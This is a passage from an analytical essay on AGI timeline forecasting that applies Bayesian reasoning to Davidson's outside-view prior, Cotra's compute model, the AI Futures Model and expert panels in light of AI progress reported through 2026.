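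The real correlation is probably much lower. If the shared inputs could make both waits too long or too short by the same factor, typically about 1.6 (a deviation of 0.2 on the base-10 log scale), the correlation would be only 0.1. Even this may be too high, since most of Davidson's weight is on rules that don't use Cotra's projections. On these numbers, the overlap moves the median by only about three years, but it raises the probability for 2030 by half, from 1.7% to 2.5%. Correcting for it therefore matters more for forecasts of the next few years.

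### Using only calendar-year trials

The simplest remedy is to use only Davidson's calendar-year trials, counted from 1956, which removes the shared evidence. These trials don't depend on prices, spending or an estimate of the brain's computing power. Starting in 2000 instead would bring the brain estimate back in, because Davidson based that date on it. With his 10% probability that AGI is impossible, the prior gives a 2.4% chance of AGI by 2030, 7% by 2050 and 16% by 2100, each about four percentage points below his published figure.

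The drawback of defining trials by calendar year is that a year in which training computation grows fivefold counts the same as a year in which it doesn't grow at all. Trials based on research inputs use more information, which Davidson considered a reason to give them more weight, but they also involve more speculation, which he considered a reason to give them less. He found the two reasons about equally persuasive, so he gave each kind of trial the same weight.

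Calendar-year trials are a good choice for a forecaster who updates the prior on the compute model, but a poor one for a forecaster who averages the two. Such trials leave information about research inputs out of the prior. An update can recover most of it, because the compute model brings the growth of computation back in through the likelihood, and the prior then has to cover only what the compute model leaves out. An average has no later step that restores the information, and each forecast in it is supposed to be complete, so the omission makes the prior a worse forecast.

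A forecaster can lose less information by dropping the computation rules and keeping the trials based on researcher-years, which don't use Cotra's projections. That version gives the 5.1% for 2036 used in the example with the odds. It still isn't entirely separate from the compute model, because the same enthusiasm for AI attracts both researchers and money for computation.

The prior curve used in the table of correlations is already close to the calendar-year version, so its updates contain little double counting. Updates to the wider curve, which matches the published 6% for 2030, contain more double counting. The wider curve probably gave a higher updated probability for 2030 partly because the compute model repeats some of the evidence already in that curve.

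Even calendar-year trials don't guarantee that the prior is independent of the compute model. Davidson said he sometimes adjusted his inputs based on whether the resulting probabilities seemed reasonable, and he had Cotra's draft when he wrote. Her forecast might have influenced what seemed reasonable to him, though nobody could measure how much.

### Do forecasters copy one another?

One reader of Epoch AI's review argued that the inside-view forecasts were less independent than they looked, because Cotra and Karnofsky had influenced each other through conversation, and the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Samotsvety team had already taken Cotra's model into account. The reader saw this as an echo chamber, so gave much more weight to full outside views such as Davidson's.

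Some evidence suggests that people in this community relied heavily on Cotra. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports an October 2022 survey of 91 EA Forum and LessWrong users. When asked whose views they deferred to, respondents named themselves and Cotra each at least twice as often as anyone else. Anyone could respond, so the sample may not represent even the forums' users. Respondents who relied on their own judgment may also have formed it partly by reading Cotra.

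The argument applies mainly to Epoch AI's judgment-based forecasts. The four that the reader described as connected (Cotra, Karnofsky, Metaculus and Samotsvety) had 92% of the weight in that group. Epoch AI combined these forecasts separately from the models, so their agreement did not directly increase the weight of Cotra's model in the average of the models. It could have done so indirectly if staff trusted her model more because so many people they respected trusted it.

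If nine people repeat a tenth person's forecast, a careful reader should count the ten as one forecast and give it the weight it would have had alone. The copying isn't evidence that the forecast is wrong, and correcting for it leaves more weight for outside views only if the reader had been counting the copies. It also doesn't show that an outside view is independent. Davidson thanked Cotra, Carlsmith and Karnofsky for comments on his report, and his computation rules use Cotra's projections. A reader who wants an independent outside view has a better case for using the calendar-year version of Davidson's prior than the full one.

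Forecasters can make copying easier to detect by publishing the views they would hold without deferring to anyone. In *broad timelines*, on the EA Forum, one forecaster describes doing roughly this to avoid "deference cascades", in which people adopt one another's views until nobody can tell where the views came from. Deferring to others would have made that forecaster's distribution slightly wider and its median later. But the forecaster had formed the supposedly independent view by talking to many other people, and so found it hard to separate from the deferential one.

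## How much the evidence of 2021 to 2026 should move the prior

Davidson's prior now gives AGI a 4.6% chance of arriving by 2036, while some forecasters expect it within a year or two. Odds at 4.6% are about 1 to 21, so raising the probability to 50% would take a Bayes factor of about 21, meaning evidence about 21 times as probable if AGI will arrive by 2036 as if it won't. Starting from the 8% he published in 2021, it would take a factor of about 12.

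| Starting probability of AGI by 2036 | Factor to reach 20% | Factor to reach 50% | Factor to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0%, full prior in 2021 | 3 | 12 | 46 |
| 4.6%, full prior, no AGI by the end of 2025 | 5 | 21 | 83 |
| 2.9%, calendar-year trials only, no AGI by the end of 2025 | 8 | 33 | 134 |

The second row already accounts for the years without AGI, so it is the right starting point for adding other evidence. The third row assumes AGI is possible and suits a forecaster who counts the growth of training compute as evidence, because the full prior already includes a forecast of that growth.

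A factor of 21 is not enormous. Five heads in a row are 32 times as probable with a two-headed coin as with a fair one. But "not by 2036" includes both arrival between 2037 and 2100, which has a probability of about 12% after the prior is updated on the years without AGI, and arrival later or never, which has 83%. Evidence that AGI will arrive this century, without any indication of when, would count only against the 83%. Even if it ruled out the 83% completely, AGI by 2036 would have 4.6 of the remaining 17 percentage points, a probability of 27%. Raising that to 50% would take further evidence that is about 2.7 times as probable if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it arrives later this century.

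### Scoring forecasts on results short of AGI

The prior gives only the probability that AGI has arrived by each year. It gives no probability that AI will prove an open theorem by 2026, so even a surprising proof can't count for or against the prior as a forecast. A forecaster who wants to update the prior on such a proof has to get the likelihoods from another source.

Part of a compute model can be checked against what has happened so far. Cotra's trends implied that $1 billion would buy about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, and the largest training run that Epoch AI listed in 2026 used about 5 × 10²⁶. The half of her model that forecasts how much computation developers can afford has therefore held up well so far. Her anchors can't be checked this way, because they estimate how much computation transformative AI needs but not what a model trained with a small fraction of it should be able to do.

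We can estimate likelihoods from the forecasts of people who hold each view. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores, such as on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Once a score is known, we can divide the probability one group gave it by the probability the other gave it. This ratio is only a rough Bayes factor, since the groups may also differ in how closely they follow AI.

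A result that everyone expects has a factor near 1, even if it looks impressive. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study, asked experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) which results would change their minds. They expected to learn little if AI beat people at the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, a test of AI research skill, because many already expected this by 2027. They expected to learn more from success at open-ended, month-long research projects. Assuming such success, the median probability of AI progress becoming three times as fast rose to 20.5% for experts and 18% for superforecasters.

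### Four findings from 2026

The biggest surprise was in mathematics. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd, who had argued in early 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at only 7%.

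The result was therefore unlikely even for someone who took early AGI seriously. It should have been even less likely for someone who expected AGI after 2100, but perhaps not by a huge factor, because AI could become superb at mathematics while remaining poor at much other work. Proofs are unusually easy to check, which makes mathematics a good subject for training AI.

The second finding comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI. It measures how long a software task can be, in hours of an expert's time, before AI's success rate falls below 80%. In May 2026 it reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) had just asked a panel what the record would be at the end of the year, and the median answers were between three and four hours, so the result came more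 than seven months early. But the same panel's median date for AGI is around 2050. Since people who expect AGI at mid-century had predicted nearly this result, it is only weak evidence for 2036 over 2050.

The third finding, which bears more directly on timing, comes from METR staff who worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewing employees and examining internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), a news summary, puts the underlying benchmark estimate at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Including all developers' models lowers it to 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains. METR's *Independent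 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the staff found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate that AI alone is speeding up AI research by 1.7 times. This surprised even forecasters who expected AGI early. Less than three months before the update, the most aggressive of the group's own model forecasts had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. If AI is already speeding up research this much, the remaining steps to AGI should take less time, so this kind of evidence could distinguish between a forecast of 2036 and one of 2060.

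The fourth finding is that AI systems still fall short of the standards Epoch AI applies to its staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave AI systems work that the staff regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded it by those standards. The best two models averaged 65%. In November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of six models met the employee standard, although Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. This shortfall is just what we'd expect if AGI is decades away, but it is also quite probable if AGI will arrive in 2033, since AI that passed such tests everywhere would already be close to AGI. It is therefore only weak evidence against early AGI.

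The next table gives rough numbers for three of the findings. It omits the time horizon because its factor is close to 1. Todd's 7% and the 4% ceiling from Lifland and colleagues stand in for the probabilities if AGI is near. The other numbers are invented to show how the calculation works.

| Finding | Probability if AGI arrives by 2036 | If it arrives from 2037 to 2100 | If later or never |
|---|---|---|---|
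| AI solves a Millennium Prize problem | 7% | 3% | 1% |
| AI makes AI progress 1.7 times as fast | 4% | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| AI falls short of Epoch AI's employees | 70% | 90% | 95% |

If the first two findings are independent, they raise the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4.6% to 59%, and the shortfall lowers it to 52%. But the same improvement in AI models may explain both the mathematics and the acceleration. If the mathematics adds nothing to what the acceleration already shows, the probability is only 21%. A forecaster who treats every impressive result as independent evidence that AGI is near can therefore end up far too confident.

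Another danger is picking findings after the fact, because 2026 produced many results and the striking ones are easiest to remember. Forecasts made in advance avoid this problem. Todd found that most of the forecasts he checked had predicted progress that was too slow. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd had predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, but the best score was 94% by September. He had often placed his forecasts halfway between the faster trend since 2024 and a return to the older, slower one. The faster trend continued, so on these questions he would have done better by extrapolating it. He and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now.

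At least one detailed inside-view forecast erred in the other direction. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI automating its own development and reaching superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised that figure to about 75%.

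Together, these results make a factor of 21 plausible. In most futures where AGI takes centuries, AI would be unlikely to be this capable in 2026, so the 83% should shrink a lot. The last factor of 2.7 depends mainly on the acceleration, and most of the evidence for that is secret.

### Forecasters who moved, and forecasters who didn't

Some forecasters had already updated a lot before any of these findings. In January 2023, Samotsvety shifted from outside-view to inside-view models and forecast a 60% chance that AI would pass the demanding Turing test by 2050. Moving from Davidson's 11% to 60% requires a Bayes factor of 12. Epoch AI described explicit models as roughly "prior-forming" and judgments such as Samotsvety's as "posterior-forming", and inferred that the judgments drew on much information the models lacked. Some of its staff gave inside-view and outside-view models equal weight,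 and others favored inside views.

Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament stayed much closer to an outside view. The 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting and trying to persuade one another. Some of their questions matched inputs to Epoch AI's Direct Approach, a compute model like Cotra's. The Direct Approach bases its estimate of the computation required on how AI performance improves with scale, whereas Cotra's model bases it on biology. Rose Hadshar and the institute put the participants' answers into the Direct Approach and compared its output with the dates the participants gave when asked directly.

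| | Superforecasters | Experts | Epoch AI's default inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in spending | 6–11% | 6–20% | 34–91% |
| Model's median date for transformative AI | 2065 | 2052 | 2036 |
| Model's probability by 2070 | 53% | 65% | 76% |
| Participants' own probability by 2070 | 3.75% | 16% | |

The participants evidently didn't believe the model's conclusion followed from their inputs. If the superforecasters' 3.75% were a weighted average of the model's forecast and another forecast, the model's weight could be at most 7%, even if the other forecast were zero. For the experts, the limit is 25%. These figures are based on group medians, so they may not describe any individual. The survey also defined transformative AI by world output growing more than 15% in a year, which could happen well after AI became capable of causing it.

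The superforecasters were right to doubt a model whose estimate of the compute needed for AGI nobody could check, but their forecasts of its inputs were far too low. The 11% annual spending growth they forecast, combined with the fall in hardware prices that Cotra assumed, would multiply the size of training runs by less than 1.5 each year, while the actual growth was fivefold. These low forecasts may have made early AGI seem less plausible to them, though they were skeptical even of what those forecasts implied.

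### A compute model that learns from AI's progress

The AI Futures Project, the research group that wrote *AI 2027*, released the AI Futures Model in December 2025. The model still depends on compute, but it uses trends in what AI can do to estimate how much compute AGI requires. Unlike Cotra's model, it also accounts for AI speeding up its own development.

The model tracks effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. It first estimates how much effective compute an automated coder needs, meaning AI so useful for programming that a leading company would sooner lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. Automating coding then speeds up research, which makes effective compute grow faster. The next milestone is a superhuman AI researcher. A company would do better with only this AI than with only the best human researchers. To reach this milestone,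 AI also has to improve at "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The results come from many simulations with different parameter values, some based on data and the rest on judgment.

The AI Futures Project first used METR's time horizons to set the requirement for an automated coder. In August 2026, it added two more methods, one based on AI company revenue and the other on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. A simplified version of the uplift method uses three estimates from Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author: uplift was 2, its excess over 1 was doubling every five months, and an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028.

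Each author combines the three methods in a weighted mixture, so the averaging happens inside the compute model. The three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo more confident. But the methods share the rest of the model, and the group acknowledged that wanting to confirm their existing views might have influenced the parameters.

Brendan Halstead and Eli Lifland then adjusted the model's results by hand. Halstead thought its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035 were too confident, and lowered them to 60% and 80%, partly to allow for unknown errors. Lifland moved his dates later for the same reason and because data might run short. None of the adjustments they list uses a base rate for ambitious technologies. The closest is Lifland's observation that their previous model gave 2028 for a similar milestone, while his own later guess of 2030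 now looks better, but this is a reference class with only one member. Still, Halstead's change is equivalent to putting 11% to 14% of the weight on a forecast with no chance of an automated coder by 2035. Someone who used a base rate as a fallback in case the model was useless could make a similar adjustment.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In November 2026, METR's findings led the whole group to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. Davidson's prior gives AGI about a 0.4% chance of arriving in 2027, so the evidence would have to multiply the odds by roughly 125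 to reach 35%, or 430 to reach 65%. The group's milestone is also harder than Davidson's in one respect, because AI has to match top experts.

Lifland and colleagues also did a Bayesian update of the compute model itself. They kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 by November 2026, which gives the evidence a likelihood of one in those simulations and zero in the others. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in the remaining simulations was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the median moved later. Simple extrapolations that didn't use the full model gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

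Filtering like this selects the simulations that best fit the surprising result and assumes that one of them describes the world. But a model that gave less than a 4% chance to what happened may be wrong in a way that no choice of parameters would fix. The paper looks for an explanation but reaches no firm conclusion. A forecaster with an outside-view prior could fall back on it here, but progress was faster than the model predicted, so distrust of the model is not by itself a reason to expect a long wait.

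In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) also reasoned from measured acceleration. She argued from METR's report that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. This conditional claim is much stronger than anything in her 2020 forecast, and it does not rely on estimates of the brain's computation.

### A panel that expects mid-century

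The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave much later dates in April and May 2026. Panelists forecast when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. AGI here means a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks and costs no more than five times as much as a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree on this before 2100. If it happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year is 2047.

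Multiplying by the 80% puts the experts' probability at roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. If their milestone were the same as Davidson's AGI, moving his prior to their figure for 2036 would mean multiplying the odds by less than 5. Moving his 17% for 2100 to their 80% would mean multiplying the odds by about 20.

If we assume that AGI arrives this century, Davidson's prior gives 27% by 2036 and about 45% by 2050, which is close to the experts' 25% by 2039 and 50% by 2050. Someone who started from his prior and learned only that AGI would very probably arrive before 2100 would therefore make a forecast similar to the experts'. Their forecast is what we'd expect if they had learned from progress that AGI is achievable but little about when it will arrive, though nothing indicates that they reasoned this way.

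The panel answered before the mathematics result and METR's report, so the gap between its dates and those of the AI Futures Project partly reflects six months of news. The panel may also be slow to change its forecasts. In mid-2025, some of its experts rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. When they rated it again in this survey, their mean forecast had risen only from 7.86 to 8.06.

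The forecasts in this section date different events, which the next table keeps apart.

| Forecast | Milestone | Probability or date |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, given no AGI by 2025 | virtually any cognitive task, at no more than human cost | 4.6% by 2036 |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | world output grows more than 15% in a year | 3.75% by 2070 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at up to five times human cost | 80% by 2100; if so, median 2050 |
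| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers that make human ones unnecessary | likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | top human experts matched at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

AI could replace AI researchers before it could do every office job, and it could do both before output grew by 15% in a year. Some of the gap between 2027 and 2050 therefore comes from forecasting different events, but hardly all of it, because the event in the last row requires at least as much ability as the panel's milestone.

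### Can forecasters measure the distance to AGI?

Davidson accepted that his method stops being useful when a steady trend shows how close the goal is, as with the number of transistors on a chip. Forecasters who ignore his prior can say that AI now has such trends. Time horizons, benchmark scores and coding uplift have all risen for long enough to extrapolate, and Cotra had no comparable trends in 2020.

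But unlike a transistor forecast, an AGI forecast has no known endpoint. In April, Kokotajlo moved his date forward partly because, impressed by a new model, he cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. At the four-month doubling time he was using, that change alone makes the date about six months earlier. The AI Futures Project later said it was unclear whether any finite time horizon would correspond to an automated coder, which is why it added the other methods.

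Benchmarks can also exaggerate how close AI is to doing real jobs. Hong and colleagues note that many benchmarks compare new AI with older AI instead of with people and favor tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train AI for the tests. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks, but Astra scored 17 percentage points lower than Fable on Epoch AI's own work.

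Forecasters have also read the same trends in opposite ways within a short time. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* (2026), which tracks public forecasts, shows that Todd was the only person in its collection who moved to an earlier date during 2025, but everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved earlier. Such swings suggest that a few months of benchmark results are weaker evidence about AGI's date than they seem at the time, although good Bayesians do change direction as evidence comes in.

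Each side has a point, but about a different quantity. The trends measure fairly well how fast AI is improving, and forecasters who assumed it would slow down have mostly been wrong. How far AI still has to go is much less certain. A base rate can still help there, by keeping some probability on the last part of the work being much longer than the benchmarks suggest. A forecaster who gives that possibility 10% to 15%, as Halstead in effect did, can still expect AGI soon.
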